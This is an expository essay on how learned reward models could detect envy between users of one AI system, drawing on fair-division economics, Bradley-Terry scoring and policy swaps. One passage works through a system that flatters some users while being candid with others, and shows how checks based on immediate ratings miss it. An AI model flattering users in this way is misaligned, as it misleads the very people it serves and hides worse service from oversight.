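# What a learned reward model must represent to detect envy between users of one AI system

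## Envy between users and how reward models learn

No-envy, or envy-freeness, is a fairness criterion from economics. A division of goods satisfies it when nobody, judging by their own preferences, would rather have what another person received. An AI system that answers many people satisfies it when no user would rather have had the response that went to someone else. Checking this requires knowing how each user evaluates responses that the system wrote for others. Developers of language models already train a reward model, a model of human judgement that scores responses and guides the system's training. Whether it could be used to detect envy depends on what it represents about individual users. No published study seems to have checked a language model for envy with a learned reward model, so the answer has to come from economics, recommender systems and research on personalised reward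 models, connected by some short derivations.

### The no-envy test

The idea predates its name. Thomson (2007), in the survey *Fair Allocation Rules*, finds it in a few pages that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen published in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. It became known through Duncan Foley, who in 1967 wanted a standard of equity for economies with both public and private goods. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes Foley's instruction: "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". If nobody is willing to change, the allocation is equitable. The test was later used in political philosophy, where Ronald Dworkin's 1981 theory of equality of resources relies heavily on it, according to the *Editors' Note* to the economist Hal Varian's essay on Dworkin.

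The form in common use goes back to Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*. If each person cares only about their own share, changing places comes down to comparing shares. Write u_i(y) for user i's evaluation of a response y, and y_i for the response that i received. User i envies user j when

u_i(y_j) > u_i(y_i).

The envy gap is the difference u_i(y_j) − u_i(y_i), and an allocation is envy-free when no pair of users has a positive gap. Whether user i envies user j depends only on how i evaluates the two responses.

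The assumption that people care only about their own share seems safe when two people ask an AI for a recipe. It is less safe when two applicants for one job ask for a cover letter, because each letter is worth less if the rival has a good one too. Thomson distinguishes exchanging the two shares from giving i a copy of j's share while j keeps the original. These operations are equivalent for the recipe but differ for the letter. The discussion below covers only the recipe case, as most of the literature does.

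An invented example will serve throughout. Ana and Ben ask one system the same question, and it can give a short answer S or a long answer L. Ana rates S at 8 out of 10 and L at 3. Ben rates S at 4 and L at 8. The system can serve them in four ways.

| Ana receives | Ben receives | Ana's rating of hers | Ben's rating of his | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | L | 8 | 8 | nobody |
| S | S | 8 | 4 | nobody |
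| L | L | 3 | 8 | nobody |
| L | S | 3 | 4 | both |

In the last row Ana's envy gap is 8 − 3 = 5 and Ben's is 8 − 4 = 4.

This criterion does not depend on feelings, so the last row counts as envy even if Ana never learns that Ben exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy* points out that people can prefer someone else's bundle without envying it in the ordinary sense, and can feel envy in an envy-free allocation if they resent the other person's happiness rather than the other person's goods. Several economists have disliked the word "envy" for this reason. Velez calls allocations that pass Foley's test "noncontestable". Thomson mentions "permutation-proof" as another candidate but keeps "envy" only because it is the usual term in the literature.

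### Equal treatment and equal satisfaction

Giving everyone the same thing always passes the test, since nobody can prefer a copy of what they already have. But unequal treatment can also be envy-free, as when Ana gets S and Ben gets L. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan and Noothigattu, 2018), which brought the criterion to machine-learning classifiers, gives the example of Bob, whose credit card offer has worse terms than Alice's. According to the paper, the difference is not unfair if Bob prefers his own offer, whether because its rewards suit him or because he would not qualify for hers. No-envy does require a weaker kind of equality. Two users with identical preferences must receive responses they consider equally good, or one would envy the other.

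Equal satisfaction differs from no-envy because it requires everyone to reach the same level of utility. The last row of the table is the only one with envy, yet its two ratings are nearly equal, at 3 and 4. When both users get S, their ratings are far apart, but neither envies the other. Equal satisfaction also requires comparing utility between users, which no-envy does not. Saying that Ana at 3 is about as well off as Ben at 4 assumes that a point means the same on both scales. If Ben were a harsher marker and all his ratings were halved, the first row would change from 8 and 8 to 8 and 4. The two ratings would no longer be equal, but the envy column would stay the same.

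In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) count this independence among the criterion's main attractions. They also object to equal satisfaction because a system can serve some users' tastes very well and others' less well, and the only way to make the two groups equal is to serve the first group worse, which helps nobody. In their experiments, equalising utility even created envy.

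### Why responses differ from cake

Fair division developed around goods that run out. If Ana gets a slice of cake, Ben can't have it, and this causes most of the difficulty. But an AI system can give the same response to both of them. Balcan and Noothigattu note that assigning everybody their favourite outcome is one envy-free solution in their setting. Do and colleagues prove the same for recommendations in one line: if Ana's policy (the rule by which the system answers her) is the best possible for Ana, then it is at least as good for her as Ben's.

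The proof holds even when the system's options are limited, as long as each user gets the option they most prefer from the same set. Economists use this fact even for scarce goods. If everyone has an equal budget and buys the bundle they prefer at common prices, no one envies anyone else, because each person could have afforded any other person's bundle. In an AI system, envy can arise only if the system fails to pick a user's best option or if different users have different sets of options.

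A wrong model of the user produces the first kind of failure. Do and colleagues simulated it with film ratings from 2,000 MovieLens users and listening histories from about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm, with 2,500 items in each case. They used an algorithm to fill in the missing entries, treated the completed tables as the users' true preferences, and trained a recommender on 70% of the data. The recommender described users and items by a limited number of latent factors, which are learned numbers that summarise taste. With one factor there was no envy, because every user received the same popularity-based recommendations. Envy appeared with a few more factors, then fell again once there were enough to capture the preferences properly. Because an algorithm also supplied the "true" preferences, the amounts of envy measured are weak evidence about real users. The overall pattern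 is still plausible, and it suggests that a partly accurate model of users can create envy that would not arise without personalisation.

Limited computing power can make responses scarce again. If two users both have Ben's tastes and the system has enough computing power for only one long answer, whoever gets S envies the other by 4 points. Velez describes the equivalent problem for ordinary objects. When two people care only about which object they get and want the same one, no division of money between them removes the envy. Balcan and Noothigattu apply the test to probability distributions over outcomes. By that test, neither user envies the other before a coin toss, because both have the same chances, worth (8 + 4)/2 = 6 to each. After the toss, the loser would still prefer the other response. Giving each user an equal computing allowance, spent on the answer that user likes best within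 it, would satisfy the common-set condition, but both users might then get S.

In Velez's model, a person's share consists of an object and an amount of money, and envy compares the two together. Service tiers, which look like the plainest case of unequal option sets, therefore don't necessarily create envy. A free user may well prefer a subscriber's answers, but they envy the subscriber only if they would take both the better answers and the fee. There is probably no envy if the subscription is open to all and the free user has declined it, but there may be if the company offers the tier only to certain customers.

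Operators also have their own aims, which Balcan and Noothigattu write as a loss function, for example lost revenue. They look for the classifier with the smallest loss among those that are envy-free. Even a well-meant objective can create envy. Do and colleagues examine a rule called equity of exposure, which protects the suppliers of items by showing each category to a user in proportion to its relevance for that user. Suppose one user values item a at 1 and item b, from another category, at 0.5, while a second user values item a at 1 and item b at 0. Under the rule, the first user sees item a two-thirds of the time and item b one-third, which is worth 2/3 + 1/6 ≈ 0.83 to them. The second user sees only item a, which the first user would value at 1. The first user therefore envies the second because the first has broader tastes.

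### Equally bad responses for everyone

An operator who cares only about cost can easily pass the test by serving S to everyone if S is cheaper to produce than L. Ben stays at 4, but he has nobody to envy. Sending every user an empty reply would also pass. The criterion's main limit is that it compares what people received only with what others received, not with what the system could have given them.

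The usual reply is to require efficiency as well as no-envy. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Thomson reports that much of the early literature used "fair" for allocations that were both envy-free and efficient, but he prefers to state the two conditions separately because fairness in ordinary language doesn't suggest efficiency. In the Ana and Ben table, giving both users S is inefficient because the system could make Ben better off by switching him to L, without making Ana worse off. Giving both L is inefficient because the system could make Ana better off by switching her to S, without making Ben worse off. Only the first row, with S for Ana and L for Ben, meets both conditions.

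When answers can be copied freely, efficiency alone gives all users their favourite, so no one envies anyone. The two conditions can conflict when something is scarce. If the two users have Ben's tastes and the system can give only one long answer, giving both of them S is envy-free but wasteful, while giving one of them L is efficient but leaves the other envious. The same conflict arises in production economies, where Thomson notes that an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient may not exist when people differ in productivity.

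Because of this limit, finding envy is more informative than finding none. The test may detect no envy even when service is terrible. When it does detect envy, the system has already given someone else a response that this user would have preferred. Where copying a response takes negligible resources, only the system's own rules or errors kept the user from getting it.

### From pairwise choices to a score

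Training on large amounts of text makes a language model fluent, but it does not teach the model which of two fluent answers people prefer. Developers usually learn this by collecting comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one. Choosing between two responses is easier than scoring each out of ten, and it avoids the problem of some annotators scoring more harshly than others.

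A reward model turns many such choices into a numerical score r(x, y) for any response to any prompt. It is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

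The logistic function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, two points about 0.88, and four points about 0.98. Conversely, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds of the choice, so if annotators pick y over y′ three times out of four, the scores that fit best differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

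Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the model scores the winner two points below the loser, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. If it scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction and no loss. A score of 6 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training objective gives no basis for comparing it with a 6 on another prompt.

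Developers then use the score to train the policy. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, and unrestrained optimisation tends to produce odd responses that score higher than they should. A simpler method, which needs no further training, is to generate several responses and return the one with the highest score.

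Suppose Ana and Ben are among the annotators, and their ratings behave like scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Ana's five-point preference makes her choose S over L with probability σ(5) ≈ 0.993. Ben's four-point preference makes him choose L over S with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.982. The standard set-up pools their choices and trains a reward model that takes the prompt and response as inputs, but not the annotator's identity.

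## The comparisons an envy check needs

### The evaluation table

Suppose the system has given Ana the long answer L and Ben the short answer S, which is the only allocation in the example that creates envy. The only ratings a check could use are the four that Ana and Ben would each give to L and S.

| | What Ana received (L) | What Ben received (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's evaluation | 3 | 8 |
| Ben's evaluation | 8 | 4 |

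In this evaluation table, each row shows the user who judges and each column shows the user who received the response. The diagonal entries, 3 and 4, are own-evaluations, in which Ana and Ben judge their own responses. The two 8s are cross-evaluations, in which each judges the other's response. An auditor finds envy by comparing entries within a row, which gives gaps of 5 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Comparing entries within a column shows only that Ben likes L more than Ana does, which isn't envy.

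Own-evaluations are easy to collect because users react to the responses they receive. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. This produced about 186,000 satisfaction labels, all of them own-evaluations. Users rarely see responses written for other people, so ordinary use leaves the rest of the table empty.

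With n users, the table has n² entries, of which n are own-evaluations and n(n − 1) are cross-evaluations. The exact check needs the sign of the envy gap for every ordered pair of users. The pairs are ordered because Ana can envy Ben without Ben envying Ana. Ten users require 90 comparisons, and 1,000 users require 999,000. One positive gap proves envy, but an auditor must check every ordered pair to certify that there is none.

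An envy check needs fewer comparisons if many users received the same response. If each of 1,000 users got either S or L, the check compares those two responses once for each user, which makes 1,000 comparisons. With n users and k distinct responses, it needs n(k − 1) comparisons. The saving is small for a system that writes a new text for every user, because k is then close to n.

The check also doesn't need each user's full ranking of the responses. Ranking 1,000 responses settles 499,500 pairs, but only the 999 pairs that include the user's own response matter. Ana's preference between Ben's response and a third user's doesn't affect whether she envies either of them.

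### Rescaling a row

Let f_i be any strictly increasing function, and apply it to every entry in user i's row. Because f_i preserves order,

f_i(u_i(y_j)) > f_i(u_i(y_i)) exactly when u_i(y_j) > u_i(y_i).

The verdict therefore stays the same. Squaring Ana's ratings turns 3 and 8 into 9 and 64, and subtracting 100 from Ben's turns 8 and 4 into −92 and −96. Both users still envy each other. Since every user can have a different function, the auditor doesn't need to know whether Ana's 8 means more satisfaction than Ben's 8. But each user's function must apply to that user's whole row. Adding 6 to Ana's evaluation of L alone would raise it from 3 to 9 and remove her envy.

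So a model of Ana's preferences could get every score wrong and still give the right verdict in the exact check, as long as it ordered her own response correctly against each of the others. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make a similar argument about the usual purpose of reward models. A developer who only wants to pick the best response needs the true reward only up to an increasing transformation, a property they call order consistency. An envy check needs the right order for each user separately, and the transformation can differ between users.

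### Tolerances and averages

Learned evaluations contain errors, so an auditor will usually want to ignore small gaps. A tolerance ε sets the largest gap that still counts as no envy. With ε = 4.5, Ana's gap of 5 counts as envy and Ben's gap of 4 does not. If all of Ben's ratings were doubled, his gap of 8 would also count as envy, even though he would rank the responses in the same order. A check with a tolerance therefore requires the sizes of the differences within a row. Using the same tolerance for everyone also assumes that a point means roughly the same in every row, so the check avoids comparisons between people entirely only when ε = 0.

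Do and colleagues keep all utilities between 0 and 1, as Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues do, which fixes a unit. In a recommender where a click earns 1 and no click earns 0, a tolerance of 0.05 allows five extra clicks per hundred recommendations. An auditor can count clicks but can't tell from the count whether a click is worth as much to one user as to another.

Scores from the Bradley-Terry formula use a different unit. A gap of about 1.1 means the user would choose the other person's response three times out of four. A tolerance of 1.1 therefore has a definite meaning for each user, but it measures how consistently they choose, which can differ from how much they care. Someone with a weak but steady preference for short answers gets a larger gap than someone who cares a great deal but reads carelessly.

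Even this unit depends on where the randomness in choices comes from. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each annotator chooses without randomness, according to the true utility plus a personal bias, and that the biases vary across annotators in a particular way. Under that assumption, a person would choose the same response every time, so their repeated choices reveal the order of their preferences but not the strength. Choice data therefore supports the sign of an individual's envy gap better than its size.

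Average envy is meaningful only if all users also share a common rating scale, the same assumption that made equal satisfaction hard to measure. Do and colleagues measure the degree of envy in a system by taking each user's largest positive gap, or zero if there is none, and averaging over users. For Ana and Ben this gives (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. If Ben's ratings were halved, it would give 3.5. Rescaling one user's ratings can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose one system leaves only Ana envious, by 5 points, and another leaves only Ben envious, by 4. The second system has the lower average, but doubling Ben's ratings would give it the higher average.

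Do and colleagues also report the proportion of users whose largest gap exceeds ε. This measure doesn't add one person's points to another's. With ε = 0, it depends only on the order within each row.

### Definitions that allow some envy

Do and colleagues state their definition for policies. Write π_i for the policy that the system uses for user i, and u_i(π) for i's expected evaluation of what policy π would provide. A system is ε-envy-free if, for all users i and j,

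u_i(π_j) ≤ u_i(π_i) + ε.

A single failing pair violates this condition. In a service with millions of users, some pair will almost certainly fail, and nobody could check every pair. Both papers therefore propose definitions that allow some failures.

Do and colleagues use two allowances, γ for each user and λ for the system as a whole. User i is (ε, γ)-envious if i envies more than a share γ of all users by more than ε. The system is (ε, γ, λ)-envy-free if at most a share λ of its users are (ε, γ)-envious. In their experiments, γ and λ are both 0.1. With 1,000 users, a system can meet this standard even if 100 users envy everyone else by more than ε and the other 900 each envy 100 people by more than ε. Envy then exceeds ε in 99,900 + 90,000 = 189,900 ordered pairs of users, or about 19% of the total.

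Balcan and colleagues set a single limit, α, on how often envy may occur. When two individuals are drawn at random, the probability that the first envies the second by more than β must be at most α. They also define a version for a fixed list of sampled pairs, in which at most a share α of the pairs may fail. Because the limit applies to pairs, not people, the failures can involve only a few envious users. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 users, a system could pass even if 100 users envied everyone else by more than β.

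A weakness of both definitions is that a system can satisfy them even when 95% of its users envy someone, possibly by a wide margin. Suppose a system gives 50 of its 1,000 users excellent answers, and the other 950 would each prefer any of those answers to their own. Each of the 950 envies only 5% of users, which is below γ = 0.1, so none of them counts as envious under Do and colleagues' definition. There are 950 × 50 = 47,500 failing pairs, just under 5% of the total, so the system also passes Balcan and colleagues' condition with α = 0.1.

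The relaxed definitions are useful mainly because they let an auditor check a sample of users and policies that doesn't have to grow with the service. Sampling is reasonable when envy comes from scattered errors in the system's models of its users. If the system may favour a small group, such as employees or large customers, the auditor should compare other users' policies directly with that group's.

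### Users who asked different questions

So far Ana and Ben have asked the same question, but most users of an AI system ask different ones. Suppose Ana asks how to register a small business for tax, and Ben asks for a limerick to read at a colleague's retirement party. Whether Ana envies Ben now depends on what she would get if they swapped.

The two prompts are x_A and x_B, the responses are y_A and y_B, and r(x, y, A) is Ana's evaluation of response y to prompt x. Three exchanges are possible.

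| What moves from Ben to Ana | What Ana compares with her own answer | Envy gap |
|---|---|---|
| The response | Ben's limerick as an answer to her tax question | r(x_A, y_B, A) − r(x_A, y_A, A) |
| The prompt and the response | Ben's request together with his limerick | r(x_B, y_B, A) − r(x_A, y_A, A) |
| The policy | A tax answer y′ written the way the system writes for Ben | r(x_A, y′, A) − r(x_A, y_A, A) |

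If both users ask the same question, the first two exchanges are identical. The policy swap differs from them only if the system's answers vary randomly, because it might then write a new answer.

Moving only the response makes the check nearly worthless. Ana wants to register a business and has no use for Ben's limerick, so she will not envy him however badly the system has answered her. Reward models score such mismatches much lower. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took responses that people had rated for helpfulness and attached each one to four randomly chosen prompts that it did not answer. Across five open reward models, the average score fell by about 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and by about 1.1 to 2.6 when the prompts came from a related task. With drops this large, a check that moves responses between prompts would find little envy in almost any system.

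Moving the prompt and the response together keeps the response on topic, but Ana could then be answering either of two questions. The first is whether she would rather have had Ben's request and limerick than her own request and answer. She presumably would not, since she needs to register a business. The second is about quality of service: whether Ben's limerick is better as a limerick than her tax answer is as tax advice. She could well answer yes to that.

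In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked people a question of the second kind. Annotators saw two instructions, each with one response, and either chose the response that better answered its own instruction or called the two equal. In data that included 2,000 human comparisons, two annotators agreed on 68.8% of cases for open-ended requests to an assistant, compared with 70.1% when both responses answered the same instruction. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 62% and 69%. So people can compare responses to different instructions, though for summaries they agree less often than when the instruction is the same.

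A quality comparison of this kind still differs from envy. Ben's limerick may be better than Ana's tax answer only because limericks are easier for the system to write. Ana then gets worse service than Ben, but she would gain nothing if the system treated her the way it treats him.

### The policy swap

Do and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying one user's policy in another user's context. Their audit shows a user what the system would have recommended to someone else in the same context, such as a search query or the song now playing. In the example, the system answers Ana's tax question as it would have answered Ben. If it usually gives Ben longer and more careful answers, Ana can judge whether she would have preferred such an answer.

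A user's utility for a policy is an average over the prompts that this user sends. If user i sends prompt x with probability q_i(x), then

u_i(π_j) = Σ_x q_i(x) · E[r(x, y, i)], with y drawn from π_j(· | x).

Suppose three-quarters of Ana's prompts are quick questions and one-quarter are about tax. On quick questions she rates short answers at 8 and long ones at 3, and on tax questions she rates short answers at 4 and long ones at 9. The system always gives her short answers and Ben long ones. Her own policy is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 to her, and Ben's is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5. She doesn't envy Ben overall, but she would prefer his policy by 5 points whenever she asks about tax, which an auditor who looks only at the average will miss. The average also counts a point on a quick question the same as a point on a tax question, although Ana may care much more about the tax question.

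To apply the swap to a language model, an auditor must decide what counts as part of the policy. Modern assistants adapt to stored facts about the user, earlier conversations, chosen settings and the type of account. Suppose the system has a record that Ben has run a company for twenty years, so it leaves out the basics. If Ana receives his history along with his policy, she gets an answer written for an expert, which she is unlikely to want. If she keeps her own history and receives only Ben's account settings, the swap shows whether the system puts more effort into his answers. An auditor looking for unequal effort should therefore swap only the settings, while one looking for errors in personalisation should swap the whole profile. Swapping a profile can also reveal information about its owner, which needs to be addressed separately.

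The swap takes more computation than the other exchanges because it requires responses that the system has never written, at least one for each of the user's prompts under every other user's policy. With 1,000 users and one prompt each, an exact check requires 999,000 new responses.

### The prompt offset in Bradley-Terry scores

The policy swap has another advantage when the evaluations come from a reward model trained on pairwise choices. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the same result as a proposition.

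No published source seems to extend the result to envy, but the extension takes only a few lines. Take a reward model that also receives the user's identity, and add an offset c(x, i) that can be different for every combination of prompt and user:

r′(x, y, i) = r(x, y, i) + c(x, i).

When user i compares two responses y⁺ and y⁻ to the same prompt x, the new difference is

r′(x, y⁺, i) − r′(x, y⁻, i) = r(x, y⁺, i) + c(x, i) − r(x, y⁻, i) − c(x, i) = r(x, y⁺, i) − r(x, y⁻, i).

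r and r′ give every choice the same predicted probability and therefore have the same loss, so no number of same-prompt comparisons can distinguish them.

If all users asked the same question, the offset that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined does not affect the envy check. The offset adds the same number to every entry in user i's row, so the envy gaps keep their signs and sizes.

The harm comes when prompt and response move together. Ana's envy gap then becomes

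r′(x_B, y_B, A) − r′(x_A, y_A, A) = r(x_B, y_B, A) − r(x_A, y_A, A) + c(x_B, A) − c(x_A, A),

and the last two terms can add up to anything. Suppose one model scores Ana's tax answer at 2 and Ben's limerick at 5, which suggests envy. A second model, identical except that it adds 4 to all of Ana's scores for the tax prompt, puts the two at 6 and 5, which suggests none. Both models fit every recorded choice equally well.

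In a policy swap, the offset appears on both sides for each prompt and cancels. In the earlier example, adding 10 to all of Ana's scores on tax questions raises the value of her own policy from 7 to 9.5 and the value of Ben's from 4.5 to 7, so the gap stays at −2.5.

These offsets carried information about response quality in six open reward models tested by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, probably because a network that shares its parameters across prompts generalises from one to another. Three of the models were trained on pairwise choices. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each model to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts, where people had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, while a random selection would have averaged 2.83. When they subtracted each prompt's average reward score,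 estimated from separately generated responses, the average ratings of the selected sets fell by 0.07 to 0.33.

However, the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee that the information is right. On another dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. If an auditor used such scores to compare answers to different prompts, many apparent cases of envy would reflect the prompt rather than the quality of the response. These reward models were shared across users. User-conditioned models are even less constrained, because the offset can vary by user as well as by prompt.

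### Training data that link different prompts

Developers can fix the offset with other kinds of data, such as numerical ratings. Training a model to reproduce ratings penalizes it when its average score for a prompt is wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the average rating of each prompt's responses. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained without the averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% versus 75.3%). But the top 30% of responses it selected across all prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower. A developer who measures only accuracy within prompts, as common benchmarks do, could therefore prefer the model that is worse at comparing responses across prompts.

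Satisfaction labels work in a similar way. Peng and colleagues sorted users' reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a model to predict the level for a single response. Its scores run from 1 to 4 and mean the same for every prompt. The labels indicate how satisfied users were with the answers to their own questions, so they help with the diagonal of the evaluation table, but they don't show whether any user would have preferred another user's answer.

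The most direct remedy is to collect choices between responses to different prompts. If user i chooses between y₁ as an answer to x₁ and y₂ as an answer to x₂, the predicted probability depends on the offset difference c(x₁, i) − c(x₂, i), so changing one offset without the other changes the loss. If a chain of such choices connects all the prompts, only one constant remains undetermined for user i, and it cancels in every comparison within i's row. Each user needs such a chain unless the model can infer one user's offsets from other users' choices.

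Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can produce better training data than comparing responses to the same prompt. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and under fairly general assumptions, random responses to different prompts differ more on average than random responses to the same prompt. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt choices picked better responses, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar. However, the annotators were simulated by other reward models, which already score responses to all prompts on a single scale, so the experiments don't show that people have such a scale.

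Bansal and colleagues' human data partly answer this doubt, but using them would tie the offsets to how well each response answers its own instruction. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a training method that contrasts responses to related prompts and weights each contrast by how similar the prompts are. According to Bansal and colleagues, the method contrasts a winning response to one prompt with a losing response to another. This assumes that the winning response is the better of the two, which no annotator has confirmed, and a losing response to an easy prompt may well be better than a winning response to a hard one.

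None of these datasets records whether a person would have preferred another user's prompt and response to their own. For an envy check based on pairwise data, the policy swap is the safer choice. It requires choices between responses to the same prompt, which developers already know how to collect, although the choices must come from identified users.

### Immediate and informed judgements

These comparisons take each user's evaluation as given, but users can misjudge responses. They may lack the knowledge to spot an error or the background to see why the system answered another user differently, and they may favor a response because it praises them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

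Suppose Ana asks whether her business plan is sound. The system gives her a candid answer that points out a flaw, while its policy for Ben would have given her a flattering one. At first she rates the candid answer at 5 and the flattering one at 9, an envy gap of 4. A year later, after the flaw has cost her money, she rates them at 8 and 2, a gap of −6. Ana therefore envies Ben according to her immediate judgement but not her informed one.

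The opposite case is more troubling. If the system had flattered Ana and been candid with Ben, her immediate judgement would have shown no envy (a gap of 5 − 9 = −4), but her informed judgement would have shown a gap of 8 − 2 = 6. A check based on immediate reactions would therefore pass a system that flatters some users and tells others the truth, and the flattered users would be the least likely to complain.

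The main argument for using informed judgements is that people ask about tax or a business plan because they want an answer that works, and their first impression of an answer is only a guess about whether it will. If the check is meant to find out who got the worse answer by their own standards, it should use the ranking they would give if they knew the relevant facts.

However, nobody can observe such a ranking at the time, so someone has to estimate what Ana would think if she knew more, usually the operator or a model the operator has trained. An operator who wants to pass the check could dismiss almost any complaint by claiming that a better-informed user would not make it. The criterion was appealing because it left the judgement to the user, and an estimate made on the user's behalf can take that judgement away.

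Peng and colleagues' work shows how much such a correction can matter. They found that users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so they had a language model look for these cases and correct the labels. It changed only about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset, but overruling those users moved the smaller of their two reward models a long way towards refusal. On test cases where refusing was correct, the model's accuracy was 28.5% without the changes and 90.4% with them. On cases where the system should have answered a harmless request, accuracy was 97.0% without the changes and 72.0% with them.

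Overruling someone in this way is different from informing them, because a person who wants dangerous instructions may know all the facts and still want them. An envy check that uses policy swaps does not need the correction. If the system refuses the request whoever makes it, Ben's policy refuses Ana too, and her envy gap is zero. If the system would have answered Ben, her gap is positive, and the auditor should find out why the system treats the same request differently.

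A better way to handle ignorance is to give users the missing information and let them judge. An auditor could mark factual errors in both tax answers before Ana compares them, or ask her again once she has registered the business. This corrects her factual mistakes while respecting her preferences about length and tone, which need no correction. It also limits the operator's influence, since other people can verify a marked error more easily than a claim about what Ana would think.

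Waiting for results works better for some questions than for others. Once Ana's plan has failed, she can reread both assessments of it and see which was right. But if she asked for an exercise programme, she has followed only the one she received, so she can report how well it suited her but can only guess how well the programme from Ben's policy would have.

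## Why one score per response cannot show envy

### Equal levels with and without envy

Suppose the system gives Ana S and Ben L, the best allocation in the example. Each user rates their own answer at 8, and neither envies the other. If Ana rated L at 9 instead of 3, both users' utilities would stay at 8, but Ana would envy Ben because she would prefer his answer to her own.

| | Ana's rating of S, which she has | Ana's rating of L, which Ben has | Levels (Ana, Ben) | Who envies |
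|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 8 | 3 | (8, 8) | nobody |
| Second case | 8 | 9 | (8, 8) | Ana |

Any function of the levels gives the same result in both cases, because its input is (8, 8) in each. This applies to the sum, the minimum, the difference between the best-off and worst-off user, and any more elaborate index. The cases differ only in a cross-evaluation, which a list of levels omits because it contains only the diagonal of the evaluation table.

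Economists call an evaluation welfarist if it judges outcomes only by the utility levels people reach in them. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) sets out the standard formal version, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. The evaluator starts with everyone's complete utility function, so Ana's rating of L is available. But a condition called Strong Neutrality requires the evaluator to rank outcomes only by the utilities people get in them, ignoring the functions that produced those utilities.

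Suppose both users rate a third, medium-length answer M at 8, and Ana rates L at 9. If both users receive M, the levels are 8 and 8, and neither envies the other. If Ana receives S and Ben receives L, the levels are again 8 and 8, but Ana envies Ben. Strong Neutrality requires the evaluator to treat these allocations as equally good. An envy check must distinguish them, so it can't be welfarist even if the evaluator knows every utility function.

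Morreau and Weymark find the standard version too narrow for a different reason. In their example, everyone's well-being falls by half and the unit of measurement also shrinks by half, so the figures stay the same despite the loss. They would therefore let the evaluator use the measurement scales as well as the levels. This doesn't help detect envy, because Ana uses the same ten-point scale in both of the cases above.

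A welfarist could detect the envy in the second case by comparing it with other possible allocations, but would still need Ana's evaluation of L. If the system gave L to both users, Ana's level would be 9 and Ben's would be 8, which is better for Ana and no worse for Ben. When the system can give one user's response to another without taking it from the first, every case of envy is also a missed improvement of this kind, so an evaluator who knew the levels in every possible allocation would never overlook one. But those levels include the same cross-evaluations that a direct test for envy uses.

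### The information that Arrow's axiom excludes

Economists ran into a related problem when they compared two branches of their own theory. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet three conditions that look modest:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always decide.
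- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.

The theory of fair allocation, which began with no-envy, also works with individual rankings, yet it has produced many acceptable rules. In *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation*, Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002) ask why. Varian's explanation was that picking out good allocations is a smaller task than ranking all of them. They object that a rule that sorts allocations into good and bad already ranks them in two tiers, so Arrow's theorem should apply to it too. Their own explanation is mainly that fair allocation rules violate independence.

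The theorems are about dividing a fixed stock of at least two goods among at least two people, with no production. Each person cares only about their own bundle and always prefers more. The theorems use only each person's ranking of bundles, not the strength of their preferences. The first result is that a two-tier rule satisfies independence only if it selects the same allocations regardless of what people prefer.

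The proof uses an allocation that gives everything to one person. People always prefer more, so that person can't do better under any other allocation, and the others can't do worse. Everyone's ranking of this allocation against any other is therefore known in advance, and independence fixes how the rule ranks the two. Since there are only two tiers, this fixes the whole rule.

If the rule must also select only efficient allocations and treat people anonymously, only one rule is left, and it selects the allocations in which one person gets everything. No rule can satisfy independence and efficiency and also guarantee that people with the same preferences end up equally well off.

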